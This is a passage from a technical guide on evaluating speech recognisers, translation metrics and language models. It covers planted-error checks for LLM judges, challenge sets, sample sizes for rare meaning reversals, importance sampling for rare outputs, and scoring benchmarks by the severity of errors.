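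On English paraphrases, the best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.86. The wording of the question made a large difference. The smaller Llama 3 scored 0.35 when asked which version was a "hallucination" and 0.87 when asked which one the original supported. Some other models gave the same answer almost every time or refused to choose, so it helps to swap the order of the texts and count invalid answers.

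A small entailment model scored 0.90 on the same task, higher than any language model's average, and 0.92 in Swedish. This and the clinical results make entailment models attractive as a first screen that takes little compute. An evaluator can download one, keep it unchanged for years and get the same score each time. However, entailment models did less well on most of the translation tasks, and the ones in the clinical study didn't use the doctor's question.

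Error rates in Gogoulou and colleagues' test varied by type of error with no clear pattern, so negation doesn't stand out as a special weakness. The task was easier than real evaluation in one respect, because the judge could rely on one of the two versions being wrong. A judge evaluating a single transcript has to determine whether it contains any error.

Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably catch most of the plain reversals it missed. But newer judges can still be too lenient, as GPT-5.2 may have been when it graded the notes in *Beyond WER*. A judge that ignores "not" as often as the models Yoon and colleagues tested could also miss the errors it is meant to detect.

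### Checking a judge with planted errors

An evaluator can measure the miss rate directly by planting reversals. The evaluator first takes sentences from the kind of material the judge will grade and makes two altered copies of each. One copy reverses the meaning, and the other changes about as many words without affecting it.

| Original | Planted reversal | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| I did not take it | I did take it | I didn't take it |
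| No, I don't smoke | No, I do smoke | I don't smoke |
| The swelling has increased | The swelling has decreased | The swelling has gone up |
| Take it before the scan | Take it after the scan | Take it ahead of the scan |
| The tenant owes the landlord | The landlord owes the tenant | The tenant owes landlord |

The harmless copies are essential because without them, a judge that called every change a reversal would get a perfect score. A person should check each copy in context, since removing a "no" sometimes doesn't change the meaning. Some copies should also contain ordinary recognition errors, because a reversal may be harder to detect in a messy sentence. Others should be one-word answers whose meaning depends on the preceding question.

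The evaluator then mixes the copies, runs the judge with exactly the prompt and settings it will use later, and reports misses and false alarms separately. Two invented judges show why:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals missed | 4 of 200 (2%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Harmless edits flagged | 30 of 200 (15%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The two judges have the same accuracy but suit different jobs. Suppose a recogniser makes errors in 1,000 sentences and reverses the meaning of ten of them. Judge X would flag about 158 sentences, including nearly all ten reversals. Judge Y would flag about 28 and miss one or two reversals. If a person reads every flagged sentence, X is the better choice, because the reader can discard its false alarms. If nobody reads them, counting the flags would put the share of reversals at 16% with X and 3% with Y, when the true share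 is 1%. Each judge's two error rates from the planted test can be used to correct these estimates.

An evaluation should also report misses separately for each kind of reversal, because a judge might catch every lost "not" but miss half of the swapped roles. The test needs a reasonable number of each kind, since a judge that catches all 100 planted reversals could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

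Planted errors are tidier than real ones, so the test probably overstates the judge's accuracy a little. Adding reversals that people have found in the recogniser's own output makes the test more realistic. The test sentences must also stay out of the prompt and any tuning, or the judge may do well on them but not on other sentences.

WER needs no such check because its rules are fixed. A judge's grades can change from one run to the next, as Parulekar and Jyothi found with ambiguous spellings, and the company that runs the model can update or withdraw it. An evaluator using a judge should therefore record the model's exact version, keep the prompt and every grade, and repeat the planted test whenever the model or prompt changes.

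## Building tests for rare reversals and estimating how often they happen

A hospital choosing a speech recogniser may want to know whether the system can turn "no fever" into "fever", and how often it would do so in a normal week. These questions need different data. An evaluator can find out whether the system makes this kind of error by building a challenge set, a test made up of many cases of one kind of difficulty. Estimating how often the error happens requires a random sample of real use, most of which will contain no reversal.

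A recogniser needs testing on both difficult recordings and ordinary speech, because neither test can replace the other. If it gets 10 of 200 difficult recordings of "didn't" wrong, its failure rate on them is 5%, but such speech is rare in ordinary consultations, so the rate of these errors in use will be much lower. If 500 ordinary sentences produce no reversal, the recogniser may still often get "didn't" wrong, because only a handful of the sentences may contain the word.

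### Minimal pairs and challenge sets

The basic unit of a challenge set is the minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the feature under test. To test a speech recogniser, one person might record "I did take it" and "I didn't take it" with the same microphone and background noise. A recogniser that always writes "did" gets half of these recordings right, so the evaluator should pass a pair only if both transcripts are correct. Some pairs should include a statement that people rarely make, such as a patient in pain refusing pain relief, because recognisers use likely word sequences to interpret unclear sounds and may write what people usually say.

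Tests of metrics and judges use written pairs. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, assembled 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of difficulty and 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score, and the result for each kind of difficulty is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures}}$$

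Ties count as failures. A τ of 0 means the metric passed half the examples, and a τ of 0.5 means it passed three quarters.

Amrhein and colleagues made the choice harder in three steps for names and numbers, and the same method works for negation. For example, the reference might be "The patient did not take the tablets on Monday."

| Level | Good version | Incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday, the patient did not take the tablets | On Monday, the patient did take the tablets |
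| 2 | On Monday, the patient did not take the tablets | The patient did take the tablets on Monday |
| 3 | The patient skipped Monday's tablets | The patient did take the tablets on Monday |

At level 1, the two versions differ only in the negation. At level 3, the incorrect version shares almost all its words with the reference, while the correct version shares few. A metric that passes level 1 and fails level 3 is relying on word overlap. Level 1 is easy but still worth keeping, because it shows whether an update has broken something that used to work.

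*ACES* tests metrics on opposites, such as "loved" for "hated", but has no test set for sentences that differ only by a lost or added "not". Its overall score also gives reversals little weight. Opposites fall under real-world knowledge, which has a weight of 1, compared with 5 for omissions. Amrhein and colleagues didn't expect metrics to have such knowledge and didn't want to penalize them heavily for lacking it. That weighting is reasonable for tracking progress in the field, but anyone concerned about reversals should read the results for each kind of error and ignore the overall score.

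Writing examples by hand is slow, and finding real ones is slower because critical errors are uncommon. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, automated most of the work with a program called SMAUG. To reverse a sentence's meaning, SMAUG picks a verb and its auxiliaries, such as "was seeing", and has a language model rewrite them with a negation added or removed. An entailment model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one, and people reviewed every sentence that passed. The incorrect translation is an edited copy of the reference, while the good one is a machine translation with different wording, so word overlap again favours the incorrect one.

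About 50 examples per kind of error and language pair remained after the review. Negation had only 98 in total, all translations into English, because the rewriting model works only in English. A metric that passed all 98 could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

Other teams have since used SMAUG to make larger sets. Rei and colleagues produced 2,610 corrupted translations to study which words influence a metric's score. The *xCOMET* paper reports that planted errors in negations, names and numbers lowered the metric's sentence scores by a median of around 20 points. That median drop is large, but half of the errors lowered the score by less, and those errors are the most likely to go undetected.

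A challenge set for metrics needs harmless rewordings as well as reversals, like the planted test for judges. According to *Exploring Robustness of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022), metrics based on embeddings did relatively well on negation errors but poorly at recognising synonyms, so a test with only reversals would overrate them.

### Artificial sentences and missing cues

Most sentences in challenge sets are tidier than real ones. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) tested whether translation systems copy items such as email addresses and bank account numbers correctly. They had a language model write the sentences and kept 1,000 for each of nine kinds of item in each of four languages. By their estimate, *ACES* averages only about 3.5 examples per language and category, so the larger set gives much more precise error rates. But they kept only sentences with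 exactly one such item and no grammar errors that a checking program could find. Real messages contain typing mistakes and several numbers at once, so systems may do worse on them.

Synthetic speech can make these tests too easy, because a synthesiser tends to pronounce the end of "didn't" clearly, while a tired patient may swallow it. It is better to take sentences from real conversations and have several people record both versions of each at normal speed, some of them over a poor telephone line.

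Each test item should also appear in several wordings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They studied chatbots, but a language model that writes medical notes could be similarly sensitive to wording.

Another common mistake is to test only sentences with "not". A set for medical notes should also include less obvious cues, such as "unable" and "ruled out", and reversals without a cue, such as opposites and swapped roles. Some written examples can come from DEMETR and CANNOT. The scoring must also accept different ways of expressing the same meaning, or it will count correct wordings such as "unclear" as failures, as Nguyen and colleagues' program did.

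### Mistakes in the references

An evaluator can also mistake an error in the reference for an error by the system. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters in tests of language models, many of which are machine translations of English tests. In one French item, the answer option "Wrong", a moral judgement, had become "Faux", which means factually false. In a Danish item, a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time.

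The team compared how eight language models answered the English cases and their translations. GPT-5.2 marked the translation errors and found at least one in 63% of the translated cases. After controlling for whether the model had solved the English version, a marked error was associated with a 6.8-point lower chance of a correct answer. When three other language models marked the errors, this estimated drop ranged from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Averaged across all translated cases, including those without a marked error, the 6.8-point drop amounts to about 4.3 points (63% of 6.8).

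The exact size of the effect is uncertain, since the study is correlational and GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked. But the ranking of the eight models hardly changed when the team estimated their scores without translation errors. This is a good argument for simple averages, because the errors lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

A few errors in the reference transcript can distort a rate of rare reversals. Suppose the hypothetical recognisers A and B make ten and two reversals per 10,000 words, and the reference for that text contains five wrong negations. If both systems transcribe those five passages correctly, A appears to have 15 reversals and B seven. B still ranks ahead of A, but its measured rate is more than three times its true rate, and A appears about twice as bad as B instead of five times.

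Apparent reversals are few, so it takes little time to listen to the recording for each one and correct the reference where necessary. This misses errors that the system and the reference share, which are likely when annotators start from an automatic draft. Someone should therefore also listen to a random sample of negations on which the two agree.

### How much clean text is enough

Suppose an evaluator checks a random sample of real use and finds no reversals. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

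$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no reversals in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the reversal rate at about 3/n. After 300 cases with no reversals, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000 cases if none contains a reversal, and more if any do.

| Reversals found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
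|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |

The evaluator has to choose the sample size before testing starts. Someone who finds a reversal in the first 3,000 cases and then adds 1,700 more gives the system a second chance to pass, which raises the overall risk of passing a bad system above 5%.

Requiring zero reversals in a small sample also often rejects systems that are well within the limit. System A reverses one word in 1,000, which is exactly the limit, and has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-word test. System B's rate is five times lower, but it would still fail 45% of the time. A larger sample that allows some reversals would separate the two systems better.

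### Why words in one conversation are not independent

The rule of three assumes that errors occur independently, but words in one conversation share a speaker, a microphone and a subject. If a recogniser misses one "didn't" because of the speaker's accent, it will probably miss others. A test on three thousand words from one clear speaker is therefore weak evidence of the error rate for other speakers.

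A standard correction divides the number of cases by a factor that depends on the number of cases per conversation, m, and the correlation between them, ρ:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The correlation is 0 if losing one negation in a conversation is unrelated to losing others, and 1 if the recogniser loses either all of them or none. The example below assumes a correlation of 0.1 and no reversals in 3,000 negation cues.

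| Source of the 3,000 cues | Effective number | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 600 conversations with 5 cues each | 2,143 | 0.14% |
| 60 conversations with 50 cues each | 508 | 0.59% |

It is therefore better to check a short passage from each of many conversations than to check a few conversations from beginning to end.

When the sample contains reversals, the evaluator can measure the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations, a method called the block bootstrap. Thellmann and colleagues did the equivalent with test questions, repeatedly drawing questions at random, along with all their translations and answers, and recalculating the result. The method doesn't work if the sample has no reversals, because every new sample will have none either. The evaluator can then guess ρ from more common errors, or treat each conversation as one case. With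 the second approach, sixty conversations without a reversal would show only that at most about 5% of conversations contain one.

### How much text it takes to compare two systems

To compare two systems, the evaluator needs enough text for a real difference to stand out from chance. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning that two equal systems would appear different in 5% of tests, and 80% power, meaning that the test would detect the expected difference 80% of the time. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two error rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of cases for each system is

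$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}\right)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

If system A makes ten reversals per 10,000 words and system B makes two, the formula gives roughly 14,700 words per system. In that much text, A would make about 15 reversals and B about three. With counts this small, the formula slightly underestimates how many words are needed, and clustering of reversals within conversations raises the requirement further.

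Comparing systems by word error rate (WER) takes far less text. By the same formula, about 1,900 words are enough to distinguish A's WER of 4% from B's 6%. If reversals usually fall when WER falls, as they seemed to among the best recognisers in the German interviews, WER is a useful early indicator. For systems A and B, however, relying on WER would quickly lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about reversals.

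Error rates are higher when measured over negation cues alone. The 10,000 words contain 200 cues, so A gets 5% of them wrong and B 1%, and the formula gives about 284 cues per system. Those cues still take up about 14,200 words of speech, but a program can find the sentences that contain them, so a person has to check at most 284 sentences instead of the full text. The evaluator can also use passages with many negations, such as a doctor's run of routine questions. If one word in ten is a cue, about 2,800 words are enough, though the result then applies only to that kind of passage.

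The program should look for cues in the two transcripts as well as in the reference. Otherwise it would miss every "not" that a system added.

Running both systems on the same recordings also helps, counting only the passages where one reverses the meaning and the other doesn't. Suppose A makes every reversal that B makes, plus eight more per 10,000 words. Every disagreement then favours B, and six are enough for significance, since the probability that all six would favour the same system by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. About 9,900 words would give an 80% chance of finding six. If the systems never reverse the same passage, this design doesn't reduce the number of words needed.

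### Oversampling risky passages

In a random sample, a person spends most of the time reading sentences that were never at risk. Stratified sampling divides real use into groups and checks a larger share of the risky one. The evaluator might define that group as sentences about allergies and doses, or sentences where two recognisers disagree about a negation or a number. To recover the true rate, the evaluator weights each group's rate by its share of real use:

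$$\text{estimated rate} = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of all sentences that belong to group h, $n_h$ is the number checked, and $x_h$ is the number of reversals found.

| | Risky sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| In real use | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reversals found | 20 | 1 |
| Rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Estimated reversals in real use | 100 | 95 |

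The estimate is 195 reversals in 100,000 sentences, or about 0.2%. Dividing 21 by 2,000 without applying the weights would give 1.05%, about five times too high.

The estimate depends heavily on the single reversal found among the other sentences, because it stands for 95. If the reader had found none there, the estimate would have been 0.1%, and with two it would have been 0.29%. Splitting the sample evenly is hardly more precise than taking a simple random sample of 2,000 sentences, with a standard error of just under 0.1 percentage points in both cases. Checking 400 risky and 1,600 other sentences would reduce the error to about 0.08. Oversampling risky sentences saves a lot of work only when they contain nearly all the reversals, and the evaluator has to check enough of the other sentences to know whether they do.

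### When false alarms outnumber reversals

Sampling is still needed even when a judge reads every sentence, because false alarms can outnumber real reversals, as they did with judges X and Y in the previous section. The problem grows as reversals get rarer. If 100 of 100,000 sentences are reversals, and the judge misses 10% of reversals and wrongly flags 1% of the other sentences, it will flag 90 real reversals along with 999 false alarms.

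| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 90 | 10 |
| Other sentences | 999 | 98,901 |

The judge flags 1,089 sentences, and only 8% of them are reversals. Reporting the flagged share would put the reversal rate at 1.09%, eleven times the true 0.1%. If the evaluator knows both of the judge's error rates, the correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

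With these numbers, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.01), which is the correct answer, 0.001, or 0.1%. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a slight error in the false-alarm rate changes the result greatly. If the evaluator put that rate at 0.9%, the estimate would rise to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. A planted test with 1,000 harmless edits can't measure the false-alarm rate precisely enough, because ten false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

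Having a person read the 1,089 flagged sentences is much safer. The reader finds the 90 real reversals, and dividing by the judge's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 100. The false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate, and an error in the miss rate changes it little. If the judge actually missed 20% of reversals instead of 10%, the estimate would be about 113. When there are too many flagged sentences to read, the person can read a random sample of them.

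Errors in the correction matter less when the evaluator only wants the difference between two systems. If the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for both, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels it. But the rate may differ, since a judge has more to misread in messier transcripts.

Faulty labels can also distort the false-alarm rate. Span-ACES, a version of *ACES* that marks where the error is, labels only the planted error in each translation. If a judge correctly flags another mistake in the same sentence, it is counted as a false alarm. This makes the measured false-alarm rate too high and the corrected reversal rate too low. Thellmann and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each planted error into the human reference translation, which should contain few other errors. This left 1,407 usable items. On a sample of 178, a human reviewer and GPT-5.2 agreed 93% of the time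 on whether the error had been moved successfully.

### Estimating very rare outputs of language models

Unlike most speech recognisers, a language model can produce different output each time from the same input. One good medical note therefore doesn't prove that the next one written from the same transcript will be good.

Angell and colleagues found that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small language models 313 harmful requests and counted how many got a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. It looked safer than another model, Qwen 2.5, when there were few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

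An automatic judge graded all these answers, so false alarms are a concern here too. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. This judge's false-alarm rate was probably lower, because it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo 3. If its false-alarm rate was similar for Llama, most of the 74% is real.

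Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and some failures are rarer still. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs almost always contains none. It then can't distinguish one in ten billion from something ten billion times rarer. One solution is importance sampling, which takes the idea of oversampling further. The evaluator samples from an altered source that fails more often and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

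$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failures } i}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For each failure $x_i$, $p$ is its probability under normal conditions and $q$ is its probability under the altered ones. If 20% of the altered samples are failures, and $q$ is 2,000 times $p$ for each of them, the estimated failure rate under normal conditions is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Wu and Hilton tested this on very small language models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random input would make a model predict a particular word or word fragment, using predictions with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and then ordinary sampling. The check is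 itself rough for the rarest predictions, because a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models, drawing the answers from versions of each model they had altered to be less safe. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the estimates from ordinary sampling came from 10,000 samples, in which a failure that rare occurs about once, so the validation is much stronger for more common failures.

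Importance sampling can also fail without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the altered model may rarely produce some kinds of failure that matter under normal conditions. The estimate then either misses them or jumps when one appears with a very large weight. For medical notes, an altered model that drops many negations but never swaps "before" and "after" would give a good estimate of how often negations are dropped, but almost no information about how often "before" and "after" are swapped.

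Another approach, splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability given the step before, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step's probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to the internal activity of the same small models Wu and Hilton used. The importance-sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest events, while the main extrapolation method tended to overestimate.

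The best method depended on how the researchers scored mistakes. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more, the extrapolation method did better because its estimates were usually too high. A hospital deciding whether a product is safe might prefer that bias, while a developer choosing which fault to repair first would want the more accurate method.

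In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a different problem: a product will receive far more queries than any test contains. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad answer, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low.

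A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but it can't show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The forecasts also depend on just ten test queries and assume that real queries will resemble the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

None of these studies estimated reversals in transcripts, translations or medical notes. Importance sampling also requires the probability that the model assigns to each output, which the buyer of a finished product usually can't get. A buyer can still have the product write several notes from each of many transcripts and check them all for reversals. Notes from the same consultation aren't independent, so for a given total number of notes, it is usually better to add consultations than to generate more notes from each one.

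## Scoring capability evaluations of language models and agents by consequence

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and developers usually report the share of tasks the model passed. Many of these tests now involve agents, which are language models that use software tools to change files, databases or bookings. Suppose an agent has to correct the phone numbers in a customer database. It might stop and report that it lacks permission, put a few numbers in the wrong format, or delete the customer table. Most benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) score all three outcomes as zero, so the deleted table counts as one failure among hundreds, much as word error rate (WER) counts a lost "not" as one word error.

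*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

How a benchmark scores refusals can by itself decide a model's rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions as a safety precaution. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI passed those questions on to another Claude model. With those answers included, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and came second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The difference barely showed in its average over all of the company's tests, which fell only from 75.14%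 to 74.92%.

### A penalty for wrong answers

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model that guesses can only gain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is correct, answering has an expected score of

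$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling pt from both sides leaves p > t. So to get the highest expected score, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The last column shows the result for an answer with an 80% chance of being right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
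|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but their formula gives 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a test of open models under such rules, uses 3.)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the expected score is p − t. Each score is the original one multiplied by 1 − t, so the best decision on any question is the same. The two rules differ when an evaluator averages over several thresholds. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points under the original rule and 0.9 under this one, so the strictest threshold dominates the average under the original rule.

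Previous tests had also penalised wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model by how much. Kalai and colleagues argue that rankings then depend on an undisclosed penalty, because heavier penalties favour more cautious models. If the question states the threshold, the same model can adapt and be best at every setting. An evaluator can check whether it adapts by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 0.9, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. The rule only provides an incentive, so a model that misjudges its chance of being right will still answer when it shouldn't.

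This penalty distinguishes declining to answer from answering wrongly, but it treats harmless and harmful errors alike, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say penalties matched to real harm would be ideal but impractical, because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. An evaluator who knows the application could set a higher threshold for questions about doses than for questions about birthdays.

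### How often leading models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put a fixed penalty into practice. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks models 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than being wrong. A separate language model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). Two scores follow:

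$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

In the index, a wrong answer cancels a right one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

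The 2025 results show how much this changes a ranking. The figures marked with a tilde follow from the others.

| Model (2025) | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 39% | 81% | ~49% | ~−10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | ~39% | ~0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ~49% | ~31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ~22% | ~−6 |

Of the 36 models, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index because it gave fewer wrong answers. The questions were deliberately hard, so these hallucination rates don't apply to everyday use.

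Models have since become much better at this test. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and 79% of answers correct. By the published formulas, it is wrong on about 12% of all questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. It answers far more questions correctly than its predecessors, but when it doesn't give the correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%, so a low hallucination rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge.

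The fixed penalty of 1 affects which model ranks first. Suppose a hypothetical competitor to Fable 5.2 answers only 60% of questions correctly but gives wrong answers to only 4% of the rest, or 1.6% of all questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Cautious rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 43 | 55 |
| 9 | −29 | 46 |

The two tie at a penalty of about 1.8, or a threshold of 65%. Evaluators have good reason to state the penalty in advance, because rescoring old answers like this can underrate a model. Fable 5.2 might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated a penalty of 9.

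### Medical advice

OpenAI's HealthBench gives different errors different weights. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, with positive points for things a good answer includes and negative points for faults (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The score is the sum of the points received divided by the total positive points available, so it can fall below zero.

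*OPD Before RL* (2026) prints some of the criteria for scoring answers to a person whose neck hurts from looking down at a phone. Advice on relieving the strain and improving posture earns 9 points, and a suggestion to text less and call more earns 6. An answer loses 5 points for not advising the person to see a professional if headaches, tingling, numbness or weakness develop or get worse. If these were the only criteria, an answer with both tips and no warning would score (9 + 6 − 5)/15, or 67%. An answer with the posture advice and the warning, but nothing about texting, would score 9/15, or 60%. The more dangerous answer scores higher even though the warning has its own criterion, because a weighted sum can let points for less important advice offset a serious omission.

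Weights of this kind are also hard to compare between conversations. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, warns that its clinicians' weights express priorities within one conversation and are "not a transferable severity score". The weights in a conversation add up to between 25 and 291 points. If each conversation's score were a share of its available points, as in HealthBench, a 10-point criterion would make up 40% of the score in the conversation with the lowest total and 3% in the one with the highest.

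A false statement that no rubric criterion covers may not lower the score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well such criteria distinguish original answers from answers containing hallucinations. Longer lists of criteria produced fewer ties between the two. But on HealthBench, adding criteria soon stopped making the two easier to tell apart, because extra criteria help only if they bear on the error. The planted-error check for LLM judges would therefore be just as useful for rubrics.

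HealthBench also measures worst-case performance by scoring k answers to each conversation, keeping the lowest score, and averaging these minimums over all conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, which would turn an average of 60% into 40%. This measure is valuable for patients, who usually see only one answer. But the lowest-scoring answer isn't necessarily the most harmful, since an answer can also score badly by leaving out many minor points.

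### Grading harm directly

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark around harm itself. They began with 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. For these cases they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (never do this) to 9 (always do this). Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the action is debatable. The other ratings determine how bad a mistake would be:

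| Severity | Leaving out an action rated | Recommending an action rated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, it drops one grade. A language model then identifies which of the listed actions each answer recommends. It does not have to judge how much each action matters, because people have already decided that. The model agreed with physicians on these matches about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

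The main score combines weighted recall, the share of necessary actions that the answer includes, with weighted precision, the share of its recommendations that are appropriate. Suppose a case has one necessary action whose omission would be severe (weight 24), two whose omission would be moderate (weight 8 each) and four whose omission would be mild (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 44. An answer that misses only the severe one has a weighted recall of 20/44, or 45%, and an answer that misses only the four mild ones has 40/44, or 91%. Equal weights would reverse the order, giving 86% and 43%.

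Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 because they produced stable rankings. As with Freitag and colleagues' translation weights, stable rankings don't show that a severe error is 24 times as harmful as a mild one.

In the July 2026 version of the study, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for a control that recommended nothing. In the first version, 76.6% of severe errors were omissions. Some of these omissions are probably not dangerous, because the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the rates as benchmark scores, not estimates of harm to real patients.

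The benchmark's effective sample size is also smaller than its 1,100 tasks. The tasks are 100 cases plus ten variations of each, and results for variations of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. With the correction for clustered cases in the previous section, they count as roughly 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their margins of error.

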